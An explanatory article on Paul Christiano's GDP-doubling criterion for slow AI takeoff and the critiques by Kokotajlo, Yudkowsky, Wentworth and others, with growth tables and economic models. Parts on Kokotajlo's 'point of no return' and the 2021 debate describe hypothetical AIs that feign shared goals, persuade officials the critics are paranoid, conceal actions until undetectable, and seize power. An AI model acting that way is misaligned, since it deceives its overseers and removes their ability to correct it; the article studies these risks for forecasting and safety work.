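# Christiano's GDP-doubling definition of slow AI takeoff and its critics

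## The 2018 criterion and why Christiano chose it

In discussions of advanced artificial intelligence, "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from a modest influence on the world to an overwhelming one. A long takeoff would give governments, companies and researchers time to notice problems and respond, which a short one might not. For years people argued about "slow" and "fast" takeoff without a shared way to tell them apart. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) proposed a test based on gross world product, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. If it doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, the takeoff is slow. At growth of 3% a year, output takes about 23 years to double, so even a slow takeoff in this sense would be an unprecedented economic boom.

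Others had defined takeoff before Christiano. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured it by the time a system takes to go from roughly human level to far exceeding the combined intellect of humanity. He called a takeoff fast if this took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. The economist Robin Hanson focused on economic growth rates. As Barnett recounts in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), Hanson sees economic history as a series of growth modes, each faster than the last, and argued that machine intelligence could start a mode in which output doubles within months. Hanson was still on the "slow" side of the debate, because he did not expect any single AI project to outpace the rest of the world. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) presents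 Christiano as Hanson's successor in that debate, though Christiano still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### The wording and the growth rates

Christiano predicted "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles", and he placed it "before the first 1 year interval in which world output doubles". He added a companion prediction of the same shape: an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling, and so on. Converted into steady annual growth, the doublings look like this:

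| World output doubles in | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Takeoff is slow if world GDP grows by an average of at least 19% a year for four years before it first grows by 100% in a single year. If the year of 100% growth comes first, takeoff is fast.

### Why growth, and why before superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the fast-takeoff view, went through the essay passage by passage in a chat log (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). In one passage he quotes, Christiano says he thinks the two camps mostly agree about what happens once there is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work, but disagree about the world just before it. Christiano expected weaker AI to have transformed the world already. His opponents, as he understood them,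 imagined a world that still looked much like 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower everyone else. In that scenario growth goes from 3% a year to 3000% "without stopping at 30%/year". The doubling time falls from 23 years to about ten weeks, with no period in between when output doubles every two or three years. A four-year doubling is a sign that the in-between period took place.

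Christiano measured takeoff by economic output because he saw much faster growth as one simple consequence of very powerful AI among many, and "a good barometer for other transformative effects, including large military advantages". Daniel Kokotajlo disputed this use of growth as a proxy for power in December 2020, arguing that people could lose control of AI before growth rises.

Christiano's forecast went further than his criterion required. He wrote that before there is "incredibly powerful" AI, there will be AI that is "merely very powerful". The weaker AI might bring 50% annual growth, though not 100%, and he thought the gap between the two kinds of AI would probably be years, as opposed to months or decades. At 50% growth, output doubles in about 20 months. Several years of such growth would easily meet the criterion, so Christiano could be wrong about a good part of his forecast and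 still be right about the four-year doubling.

Christiano cared about takeoff speed because it affects planning. If he was right, the most powerful AI would arrive in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening" and people were probably already alarmed. It would then be wrong to plan for a calm world in which one laboratory quietly approaches a breakthrough. Yudkowsky doubted that upheaval would produce a useful reaction. He pointed to Covid, when regulators kept to their leisurely pace and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses.

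Christiano's basic argument for expecting a slow takeoff is that a somewhat worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AI first. That AI would be nearly as useful, bringing growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. He thought this argument had a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

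Yudkowsky could accept the first step, at least in some sense, but called the second invalid. He argued that a precursor may contain 95% of the ideas in a later system but have far less than 95% of its effect. His example was AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, which he said added only a little to earlier AI techniques but broke the trend in Go performance.

The standard illustration is the chimpanzee, which has a brain much like ours but almost none of our impact. Christiano himself thought it the best argument against his view. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers will build AI to be useful at every stage, so its usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. Humans evolved from a chimpanzee-like ancestor with few genetic changes, which suggests to him that small changes in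 design can bring very broad gains in ability, whatever the designer is aiming at. Christiano's reply weakens the analogy by giving a reason why AI might develop differently, but it does not show how usefulness will rise as technology improves, and the forecast of a four-year doubling needs that rise to be fairly smooth.

### Where the factor of four comes from

Christiano could have set the ratio between the two intervals at two or ten. In a 2021 comment thread, he described the threshold as "roughly set to break any plausible quantitative historical precedent". By that account, a fast takeoff would be more abrupt than anything in the record of economic growth.

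Another commenter then pointed to an existing check, *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The corresponding author was Kokotajlo, who became a prominent critic of the criterion some months later. The check generalises Christiano's ratio. It tests whether, each time the world economy doubled in n years, it had already completed a doubling in at most 4n years before the faster doubling began. The data were Wikipedia's historical estimates of gross world product, most of which go back to a series that the economist J. Bradford DeLong compiled in 1998.

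AI Impacts found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, though no earlier doubling had taken 4,000 years or less. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, with no record of an earlier doubling that took 24,000 years or less. The evidence for this earlier case is weaker because the data points are so far apart that they could miss such a doubling. That seems unlikely, however, because at the growth rate just before 10,000 BC, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. The date fits the beginning of agriculture, around 9,000 BC.

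The three centuries after 1300 were also nearly an exception, since output doubled then but had not doubled in the previous 1,200 years. However, it had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200 and then fallen, so the later doubling was partly a recovery. The Industrial Revolution fits the pattern because output had already been doubling fast enough beforehand.

In response, Christiano conceded that his description had been wrong. He rewrote it to say that he had intended the threshold to be faster than historical precedent, but that a fast takeoff was probably similar to the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times. He did not remember exactly how he chose the number, but thought he had probably looked at the same data series. He also suspected that better data would show milder ancient accelerations, but not so mild that a factor of four would look extreme.

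His suspicion of the data is reasonable. For early history the series seems to combine population estimates with a roughly constant output per person, so the two exceptions mostly reflect farming allowing more people to live, and are weak evidence about how suddenly an economy can change. They do show that four is a round number Christiano picked by eye. A ratio of three or five would have served his argument about as well, and takeoffs just on either side of the threshold differ very little.

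### What the wording leaves open

The four-year interval has to be "complete", meaning that it ends before the one-year doubling starts, which is how AI Impacts read it. If overlapping intervals counted, nearly every one-year doubling would fall within a four-year doubling, and hardly any takeoff could be fast. For example, if growth is 3% a year until output suddenly doubles within one year, output also doubles over the four years that end with that same year.

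Even on that reading, the criterion does not guarantee four years of warning, because growth within the interval can be uneven. In a contrived example that is not Christiano's, output grows by 3% a year for three years, by 83% in the fourth year and by 100% in the fifth. This counts as a slow takeoff because output doubles over the first four years and then doubles again in the fifth. Yet the growth figures would show nothing unusual until the fourth year.

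World output might also never double in a year. Barnett calls this "no takeoff" and tentatively defines it as growth never exceeding about 30% a year. If growth rose to 40% and levelled off, it would exceed that limit and output would double in about two years, but there would be no one-year doubling for the four-year doubling to precede. It seems best to treat such a path as neither slow nor fast.

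Yudkowsky's own expectation fits the wording no better. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he predicts growth of around 5% a year until a superintelligence kills everyone, with no period of 3000% growth. He is willing to call this a fast takeoff if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counts as doubling world output. Economists do not measure output that way, and if it does not count, his scenario has no one-year doubling either.

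### Slow and continuous are different things

"Slow takeoff" and "continuous takeoff" mean different things, though many writers use them interchangeably. Barnett defines a continuous takeoff as one in which powerful AI develops roughly as people would have expected from extrapolating past progress. He builds on the work of Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years a single advance would have taken at the earlier pace. Christiano's criterion concerns how much growth speeds up between one doubling and the next, so a takeoff that follows a steep trend could be continuous without being slow by his definition.

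A family of smooth curves makes the difference exact. The example is an original illustration and does not come from Christiano or his critics. Let output at time *t* be

Y = C / (T − t)^k

where C and k are positive constants and T is the date at which the formula would give infinite output. No real economy gets there, but only the stretch before the first one-year doubling matters. Output doubles each time the remaining time, T − t, shrinks by a factor of

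r = 2^(−1/k)

If *s* years remain, the next doubling takes s(1 − r) years and leaves rs years. The doubling after that takes rs(1 − r) years, so each doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before. The doubling that ends just as the first one-year doubling begins therefore takes 1/r years. The path meets the criterion only if 1/r is at most four, which means *r* is at least 1/4 and *k* is at least 1/2.

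| k | Successive doubling times, in years | Rise in output over the four years before the one-year doubling | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 200% | slow |
| 1/2 | 64, 16, 4, 1 | 100% | slow, exactly at the limit |
| 1/3 | 512, 64, 8, 1 | 65% | fast |

All three curves are smooth before T. On the last one, growth climbs from under 4% a year to about 29% over eight years, and then output doubles in a single year. A forecaster who knew the formula could have predicted every point, but the curve still counts as a fast takeoff. Conversely, if growth jumped overnight from 3% to 20%, stayed there for four years and then jumped to 100%, the path would count as slow despite its two abrupt breaks.

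Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, makes a similar point about AI capabilities rather than AI's contribution to output. Even if capabilities improve without sudden kinks, they could improve steeply enough for takeoff to last less than a year. Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

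### The trouble with the word "slow"

Barnett wrote his survey because he kept finding that people who argued for slow or fast takeoff meant something other than he had assumed. Besides the definitions from Bostrom, Hanson and Christiano, he lists "hard takeoff" or "foom", Yudkowsky's scenario in which one AI quickly outgrows the world's ability to control it. He also includes Eric Drexler's expectation of many specialised AI services rather than a single general system, and Tobias Baumann's proposal to track how quickly autonomous AI's share of economic activity rises. These definitions cannot be ordered on one scale. Hanson, for example, rejected foom but expected output to double within months, which is faster than the four-year doubling requires.

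The word "slow" also causes confusion because it sounds like "late". A contributor to the forum LessWrong who writes as Raemon criticized the term in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024). Raemon had long thought a slow takeoff meant one that takes more calendar time, and thinks the confusion spread partly because Christiano happened to expect both a smoother takeoff and a later one. Policymakers new to the subject, Raemon warns, will make the same mistake and conclude that they have more time. Raemon prefers "smooth" and "sharp", or the older "soft" and "hard". Other writers had suggested "gradual" and "sudden" in 2022.

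Whether a slow takeoff would come sooner depends on what one holds fixed. If the difficulty of building AI that matches people across the board is fixed, a gradual takeoff should bring such AI earlier, because useful early systems speed up research, attract money and talent, and free people to work on AI. In a sudden takeoff, none of that help arrives until the end. Christiano meant this when he wrote that slow takeoff means a larger impact, sooner.

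Yudkowsky found Christiano's phrasing disingenuous, because the two sides also dispute when superintelligence will come within reach. He said that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to arrive later, measured from the present, than he does. His claim and Christiano's can both be true. Someone who thinks every improvement in AI is hard will expect progress to be both gradual and late. Someone who thinks modest ability is enough to set off explosive growth can expect a sudden takeoff soon.

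The older usage persists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field for the RAND Corporation, describes Christiano's slow takeoff as very rapid by historical standards "but continuous rather than discontinuous". Language models did the primary drafting under the direction of researchers who checked and revised the text, and the phrase may repeat what most people in the field say. It misdescribes the criterion, as the smooth curves show. The same passage is more careful in comparing Christiano's definition with Bostrom's. It notes that the two can classify the same takeoff differently if AI capabilities improve rapidly inside laboratories before anyone deploys the systems. Superintelligence could then arrive within weeks by Bostrom's measure while world output was still growing at its usual rate.

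## Kokotajlo's 2020 objection: control could be lost before growth rises

Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, argued against the criterion in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, posted on 29 December 2020. He thought people relied too much on growth, both to define takeoff and to predict when powerful AI would come. Some had told him, for example, that such AI must be at least five years away because otherwise it would already be adding to world output.

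Kokotajlo argued that the date that matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could happen when an AI with the wrong goals builds swarms of microscopic robots, but he expected it to happen earlier, perhaps when developers finish training such an AI or release it. People might also lose influence gradually over a long period. If growth rises only after the point of no return, it comes too late to serve as a warning.

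### Two effects with different delays

Faster growth would result from better AI, since Kokotajlo saw nothing else likely to speed up the world economy in the following twenty years. A loss of control to AI would also result from better AI. But faster growth and loss of control might require different AI abilities, and those abilities might take different lengths of time to take effect.

Suppose AI that can speed up the economy arrives in year 0 but takes five years to spread, while AI that can seize power arrives in year 2 and takes one year to do so. People then lose control in year 3, two years before growth rises. Other numbers would reverse the order. Kokotajlo concluded that anyone who expects the two events to happen at about the same time has to show that the abilities are closely related and that the delays are similar.

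Kokotajlo allowed that growth might rise at about the same time as the loss of control, or even years earlier, and he called the scenarios that Christiano and others had sketched plausible. He took this uncertainty as support for his view that growth is only loosely connected to what matters. That is a modest claim, since even a loose connection can be useful. How useful depends on how likely people are to lose control first, and he offered a list of ways that could happen.

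### How people could lose control first

Several of Kokotajlo's routes depend on cost and speed. New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. AI has to be cheaper than the people it replaces before it can take over many jobs, but a single system costing a million dollars a day might be enough to become the real power behind a political faction. To speed up the whole economy, companies would also have to design and test new products, build factories and compete with established firms, and a political or military takeover might be quicker. His example is Hernán Cortés, who took two years to conquer Mexico. Kokotajlo argued that a conqueror does not need a huge technological lead, because a conqueror can start small and build up.

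An AI might not need to take over if it could neutralise the people who would oppose it. Kokotajlo described these people in 2020 as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos" who wrote blog posts. If an AI had the wrong goals because its developers' safety method had failed, it would only have to persuade those in power that the method had worked and that the critics were paranoid, which many respected people would probably be saying already. A company or government that dismissed the risk could also use weaker AI to win the argument. This route may be the most plausible because it requires the least of the AI, but it becomes harder if earlier systems have already alarmed the public, as Christiano expected.

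Governments could also hoard the technology. In a cold war between great powers, most of the best AI research might not be for sale. The AI would then not speed up the world economy, even though it could.

In the last route, research tools improve faster than products spread. By the time one generation of tools had raised growth above 3% a year, researchers might have used it to build several better generations. One of these might be able to end human control very quickly. Kokotajlo called this a "sonic boom".

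Kokotajlo argued that having so many routes to losing control makes it more likely that at least one comes before growth rises. But there are also many ways for AI to be useful. In the version of *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, he replied to this objection that growth would accelerate only once AI had automated an unusually large share of human tasks, say 30%. By then, he thought, AI might well be able to bring about a point of no return. That is possible, but it depends on whether persuasion, strategy and research are easier to automate than most other work.

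Kokotajlo also sketched a more general argument, which he called a fork, that world output is a poor proxy for when people lose control. If the strategically important skills arrive together, the classic fast takeoff is more likely, and growth rises only shortly after people have lost control. If they arrive at different times, the skills that speed up the economy could come before or after the dangerous ones.

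Kokotajlo's argument is not decisive whether AI skills arrive together or separately. When he describes them arriving together, he includes a stage in which AI can do everything, but "badly and expensively". If that stage lasted several years, it could raise growth substantially, much as Christiano predicted. If the skills arrive separately, the economic ones might come first, and rising growth would then be a real warning. Much depends on how long AI remains useful but not yet dangerous, which is also a large part of the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky.

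### Europe in 1700

Kokotajlo used the European empires as a historical precedent. By 1700, he wrote, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They also dominated the oceans and coerced many coastal kingdoms in Africa and Asia. Yet world output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760, and growth did not accelerate much until about 1850.

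In the year 1000, nobody could have known which culture would dominate the world. Kokotajlo thought that by 1700 the answer was fairly clear and other peoples could do little to change it. Christiano had once compared slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. If so, Kokotajlo argued, the equivalent of the colonial conquests might come before growth noticeably rose.

A commenter on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, replied that European growth was already extraordinary by 1700. The evidence was population, on which estimates of output in this period largely depend. The commenter's figures give these annual growth rates:

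| Period | Britain | Spain | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

Even 0.14% a year was fast by earlier standards. At that rate, the world's population would have multiplied by about 4,000 between 5000 BC and AD 1000, but the usual estimates are closer to 50.

Kokotajlo replied with estimates of world output, which had grown about as fast in several earlier centuries. He had picked 1700 because it was the first date in that series when an observer might have suspected a lasting change, and he believed the point of no return had already passed by then. The commenter then restated the example at modern speeds. In this version, US output doubles in 15 years and then again in seven, and an observer suspects a new kind of growth only at the end of the second doubling. The commenter would not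 have found that surprising and was unsure whether the two of them really disagreed.

Kokotajlo conceded that the Industrial Revolution was weaker evidence than he had thought for a gap between growth and the loss of control. He also agreed that growth in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world growth, because growth would probably accelerate in those countries first.

The British figures support his concession, but Spain fits his original argument better, because it conquered Mexico and Peru in the sixteenth century while its population grew only slightly faster than before. Europe's dominance was less clearly settled by 1700, when the Mughal Empire was near its greatest extent and Qing China was still expanding. Kokotajlo warned against leaning heavily on such analogies, and this one at most makes it plausible that power can shift before growth does.

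### A definition based on five conditions

Kokotajlo proposed to define slow takeoff by the things that people actually care about when they discuss its speed. A takeoff is slower the more fully it meets five conditions in the "crucial period", the time leading up to the first potential point of no return:

- Warning shots: smaller failures come before catastrophic ones, and people can learn from them.
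- Heterogeneity: the important AI systems are diverse, not all adapted from the same trained model.
- Risk awareness: far more people are seriously worried about AI.
- Multipolarity: progress is spread widely, not concentrated in a few projects.
- Craziness: important things are happening fast, and new technology has changed the strategic situation in unexpected ways.

Kokotajlo's definition is less precise than Christiano's. Anyone with reliable output figures can apply Christiano's criterion, but nobody can say exactly how much risk awareness or craziness is enough to meet Kokotajlo's. He accepted this because he preferred a vague definition of the right thing to a precise definition of the wrong one. People may also recognise the point of no return only long afterwards, so they could not be sure at the time whether the crucial period was under way.

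Some of the five conditions can also hold without the others. For example, the public might be very alarmed while one company is far ahead of all the others. Kokotajlo saw it as an advantage that his definition makes people think about such mixtures. He later agreed with readers that the list was incomplete, and he liked one reader's suggestion to add how foreseeable the dangerous developments are. He also hoped for better numerical proxies, and thought the market value of leading AI projects was already significantly better than world output.

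Two of his scenarios show how the definitions can classify the same takeoff differently. In the first, new technology takes years to spread widely enough to affect world output. Weaker AI is already very profitable, many projects are competing, and small failures have put everyone on alert. This is a slow takeoff by Kokotajlo's definition. Somebody then builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do nearly all the cognitive work that people can. It only pretends to share its developers' goals, and it neutralises its opposition before the earlier inventions have spread. Soon afterwards, research speeds up enormously and growth jumps from 3% a year to 300%, which makes this a fast takeoff by Christiano's criterion.

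AI could be very profitable without raising growth, because an industry earning $500 billion a year accounts for less than 0.5% of output in a world economy of more than $100 trillion.

In the second scenario, a government partners with a leading technology company and requisitions the country's major computing centres. They scale up existing designs and produce an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought, or $20 million for a working year of 2,000 hours. It is worse than people at recognising and handling objects, but better at science and at predicting human behaviour. It soon neutralises its opposition, with little of the warning that Kokotajlo's conditions require. The economy changes more gradually, because the AGI is expensive, computing power is scarce, and the AGI must overcome restrictions on its actions. World output therefore doubles in four years before it doubles in one, which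 makes the takeoff slow by Christiano's criterion.

The second case is more damaging for Christiano because the four-year doubling happens, but only after people have lost control. His criterion doesn't specify when control is lost, so anyone who expects a slow takeoff to give people time to respond must also assume that they keep control until growth has risen. Kokotajlo thought the two definitions would probably agree more often than not, but that the correlation was unlikely to be very strong. The scenarios show that the definitions can disagree, but not how often they would.

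### Christiano's reply and the 2021 debate

In a later review of his own post, Kokotajlo reported that Christiano still expected growth to rise before the point of no return. One reason was that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than past products, so companies could deploy them and speed up the economy in the months or years before much better versions appeared. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not significantly change his position. He thought the point of no return would probably come before growth rose, and that such cases accounted for most of the risk from AI.

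Short development cycles would weaken the scenarios that depend on slow deployment, but not those in which governments hoard AI or the first dangerous system is too expensive for ordinary work. Short cycles would also bring the next, more dangerous generation sooner. Christiano's argument requires products to spread quickly compared with the time between generations. Another reader of Kokotajlo's post noted that past technologies such as the steam engine and the computer required costly restructuring, and that output can fall at first.

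Yudkowsky's forecast of about 5% growth until a sudden catastrophe rested partly on his view that regulation would keep much useful AI out of the economy. In his 2021 chat with Christiano, he also argued that an AI's behaviour could change abruptly at a threshold. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has a reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts, because its operators would otherwise catch it. A slightly weaker system would therefore not cause a slightly smaller catastrophe that people could learn from.

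Christiano replied that if one system could improve itself explosively in a day, a system built years earlier could have done so in a month. He also thought that if AI could end the world without warning, products earning $100 billion a year should appear just as suddenly. Yudkowsky's counterexample was a company whose dangerous AI could also drive cars. The world would end a few years before regulators would normally approve the cars.

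Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to agree on a bet. Christiano suggested betting that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, which he thought very likely. This is a much weaker prediction than his doubling criterion, since four years of 10% growth would raise output by only 46%. Yudkowsky said such growth would sound much more like Christiano's forecast coming true, as long as AI had clearly caused it and it wasn't a recovery from a pandemic. But Yudkowsky could win only if the world ended first, and they left the terms unsettled.

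In the comments, Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained why he thought Yudkowsky would give the four-year doubling far less than a 30% chance. The scenario requires several conditions to hold. AI must become capable enough to double world output without leading to superintelligence within four years, and nobody can reach superintelligence by another path in that time. Researchers have to choose to build the intermediate technology, businesses have to use it widely, and regulators have to let them. There must also be a later year in which output doubles. A reply of "Affirmed" apparently came from Yudkowsky.

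These conditions are demanding but not independent. If AI could double world output, the profits would give researchers, businesses and some governments strong reasons to make it happen. A fast takeoff as Christiano defined it also requires a one-year doubling, so that requirement counts equally against it.

The argument also affected forecasts of when AGI would arrive. Kokotajlo reasoned that if AGI came in 2030, Christiano's view implied that output would be doubling in 2029, having already doubled from 2025 to 2028. In that case, growth should probably have been rising when he wrote, and he saw no sign of it. Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster, mostly concluded that AGI was unlikely within ten years, while Kokotajlo mostly concluded that a slow takeoff was unlikely. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano had also said that takeoff would probably be fast if AGI did come within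 ten years.

The probabilities in the 2021 comments were partly the participants' own and partly guesses about them:

| Whose view | Probability of fast takeoff | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | about 30%, by his criterion | Christiano |
| Kokotajlo | 70% in the intuitive sense, about 85% by Christiano's criterion | Kokotajlo |
| Yudkowsky | 80%, with 5% for slow takeoff and 15% for something else | another commenter, as a guess |

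One commenter inferred a 70% chance of slow takeoff from Christiano's 30% chance of fast takeoff. That is probably too high, because Christiano also gave some weight to outcomes that were neither, such as no explosive growth at all. Christiano later raised his probability of fast takeoff to 40–50% in a comment on another LessWrong post, *A slow takeoff might still look fast*.

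## Would GDP show a gradual transition? Arithmetic and accounting

World output might not show a gradual transition even if AI improves steadily and nobody loses control of it. One reason is that a small sector can grow very fast for years before it has much effect on the total. Price indexes can also hide a technological revolution, and regulation can keep AI out of large industries.

The LessWrong post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If the AI part grows smoothly but much faster than the rest, it stays too small to matter for a long time and then quickly dominates. World output could therefore go almost directly from ordinary growth to a one-year doubling. The post also reports that it was hard to draw a plausible curve on which AI raises output well before it becomes superintelligent.

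### Adding AI output to human output

Christiano replied in the comments that this was the wrong curve to imagine. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so that

world output = human output + AI output

Suppose AI output triples every year and human output stays at one unit. The first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI also produces one unit, because over the next year AI output grows to three units and the total goes from two to four. Four years earlier, AI produced only 1/81 of a unit, so the total was just over one. World output therefore nearly doubles in the four years before the one-year doubling starts, and any substantial growth in human output would make that a full doubling.

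Christiano put the dividing line at roughly a tripling of AI output each year. (At that point his comment refers to "perfect complements", but the argument requires perfect substitutes.)

The same reasoning works for other rates. Let AI output multiply by *g* each year and human output grow by 3%. If human output is 1 and AI output is *a* when the year begins, the total rises from 1 + a to 1.03 + ga. It doubles if

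a = 0.97 / (g − 2)

The table gives an original calculation from this formula.

| Yearly multiplication of AI output (g) | AI output as a share of human output when the first one-year doubling starts | World output compared with four years earlier | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | – | no one-year doubling |
| 2.5 | 194% | 3.1 times | slow |
| 3 | 97% | 2.2 times | slow |
| 3.2 | 81% | 2.0 times | slow, barely |
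| 4 | 49% | 1.7 times | fast |
| 10 | 12% | 1.26 times | fast |

The boundary is just above 3.2. At *g* = 10, AI output follows a steady exponential trend, but nearly half of the 26% rise in world output comes from ordinary human growth. The post's author is right about AI that grows this fast but wrong about slower-growing AI. At *g* = 2, world output never doubles in a year, because human output doesn't double. One commenter overlooked this and sketched a future in which AI's economic value doubles every year and world output first doubles in a single year in 2033.

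When Christiano wrote, he thought the output of the most general AI systems was growing faster than threefold a year. On the simple model, that would point to a fast takeoff if it continued. He expected several things to slow the transition down:

- People and AI will complement each other to some degree, so together they will produce more than the sum of what each could produce alone.
- Computers, factories and other capital will grow more slowly than the supply of AI labour. AI research itself needs chips and large experiments, so doubling the number of researchers will not double its results.
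- Rapidly rising investment has driven part of AI's growth, and this becomes harder to sustain once companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

Complementarity can make a large difference. Suppose, for illustration, that world output equals H + A + 2√(HA), where H is what people could produce alone and A is what AI could produce alone. AI that could produce only 1% as much as people would then raise output by 21%, compared with 1% without complementarity. The boundary between slow and fast takeoff moves from about 3.2 to about 6.6, because AI affects the total much earlier. Christiano gave perhaps a 30% chance that one source of complementarity, "horizon length", would be enough for a clearly slow takeoff. Horizon length is the difference between short tasks that AI can finish alone and longer ones that still need people. Another commenter thought complementarity was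 low enough to ignore, and Christiano agreed that full automation might have big advantages over mixed teams.

The table does not allow for other forces that could make growth in AI output accelerate. Most AI systems might work on AI research, which few people do. If half of all AI labour went into improving AI, progress could speed up once that labour matched millions of people, long before it matched the billions in the world's workforce. When Christiano wrote, running more copies of an AI brought little economic return. He expected that return to rise until it at least matched the return on more human labour, so the value of AI could grow faster than the computing power behind it.

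Christiano now gave fast takeoff a 40–50% probability, but almost all of that lay close to the boundary with slow takeoff. He gave less than 10% to the abrupt jump that Bensinger had called "teleportation", though he said this depended on how one defines it. He was less confident about the four-year doubling than in 2018, but still thought weaker AI would transform the world first.

He also thought that the four-year doubling might come first on some reasonable measures of output but not on others, depending on how they value AI research. One could value an hour of human thought equally in every field, or imagine alien accountants who credit research with all its future benefits. On the aliens' measure, research done just before a takeoff would be worth a vast amount, so measured output would rise earlier, and Christiano thought a fast takeoff would be fairly unlikely. Real national accounts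 don't work this way, because they mostly record what people pay for things.

### How prices can hide a revolution

To measure real output, statisticians separate changes in quantity from changes in price. A simple method is to count how many fixed baskets of goods the world's income could buy. Suppose AI makes half the basket, by cost, ten times cheaper and leaves the other half unchanged. The basket now costs 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of what it did before, so if income stays the same, real output rises to about 1.8 times its earlier level. If the first half becomes 10,000 times cheaper instead, real output rises to about 2 times its earlier level.

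The second advance is a thousand times greater but barely changes the result, because the unchanged goods now make up nearly the whole cost. Christiano's measure therefore nearly stops rising just as the technology becomes extraordinary. The result also depends on the basket. If the goods that become ten times cheaper make up 90% of its initial cost, output rises more than fivefold.

Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, used an example economy that produces only apples and brass. In the first year it makes three units of each, at $1 per unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to $0.10 and raises production to 15 units, while the price and output of apples stay the same. Total output triples at the old prices, from $6 to $18, but grows only 1.36 times at the new prices, from $3.30 to $4.50, because each unit of brass is valued at a tenth as much.

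Official statistics usually rely on fairly recent prices, so Wentworth concluded that over long periods real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. By his rough estimate, transistors have become a trillion times cheaper since 1960, yet US real GDP has grown only about sixfold. He therefore thought that smooth growth in the past is almost no evidence about whether AI will develop smoothly. Output could look smooth even after a massive jump in AI, as long as some important goods did not become much cheaper.

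Commenters on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* objected that many countries now use chain-weighting instead of fixed prices. Chain-weighting updates the prices continually and multiplies together the growth over each short period. Wentworth had acknowledged this for the United States, which switched in 1996. The American formula takes the geometric mean of growth at old prices and growth at new prices. For apples and brass, that gives √(3 × 1.36), or about 2.02. The same year counts as a one-year doubling at the old prices and under the American formula, but not at the new prices. Christiano's criterion doesn't specify which to use.

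Wentworth thought his main point still held over the long run under chain-weighting, but he noted that a dramatic boom in one sector can raise chained GDP for a few years before falling prices reduce the sector's weight. The doubling criterion concerns growth over periods that short. His argument is therefore stronger against reading technological history from a GDP curve than against using chained GDP to detect a boom as it happens.

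One commenter defended GDP on similar grounds. The commenter argued that over a short period, prices reflect how much people value a little more of each good, so weighting by price reasonably measures how much better off they are. If people badly want more of something, its price falls slowly and it keeps its weight in GDP. Wentworth accepted most of the math but said he was not treating GDP as a measure of welfare.

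Another commenter imagined a pill that adds 30 years of healthy life. If it were expensive at first and gradually became cheaper, sales would raise GDP substantially. If it were almost free from the start, it might lower GDP by wiping out much of the healthcare industry. The commenter concluded that GDP growth has slow takeoff "built in as an assumption", because GDP growth tracks progress well only when people adopt new technology gradually.

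### New goods and full automation

A common argument against explosive growth relies on Baumol effects. As some goods become cheap, people spend a larger share of their income on the goods that remain hard to produce, and these hold back total growth. The usual version assumes that AI cannot do some kinds of work. Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, argues that measured growth could slow even if machines did everything, because they would also make new goods possible.

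In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, Trammell (2025) gives an example in which people at first consume only one good, whose production grows by 2% a year. A technological advance then automates production and makes a second good possible. For 14 years productivity grows by 30% a year, and people devote all the extra capacity to the second good. After that, production of the first good grows by 100% a year, but the economy gets no better at making the second.

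By then the first good accounts for only 1/67 of spending. Each time its quantity doubles, people value an extra unit half as much, so its share of spending stays the same. GDP therefore grows by 100% divided by 67, or about 1.5% a year, which is slower than before automation.

If nobody had invented the second good, growth would have been 30% for 14 years and then 100%, which is a slow takeoff by Christiano's criterion. The invention makes everyone better off, and output still doubles within four years during the early boom. But output now never doubles in one year, so the takeoff is neither slow nor fast.

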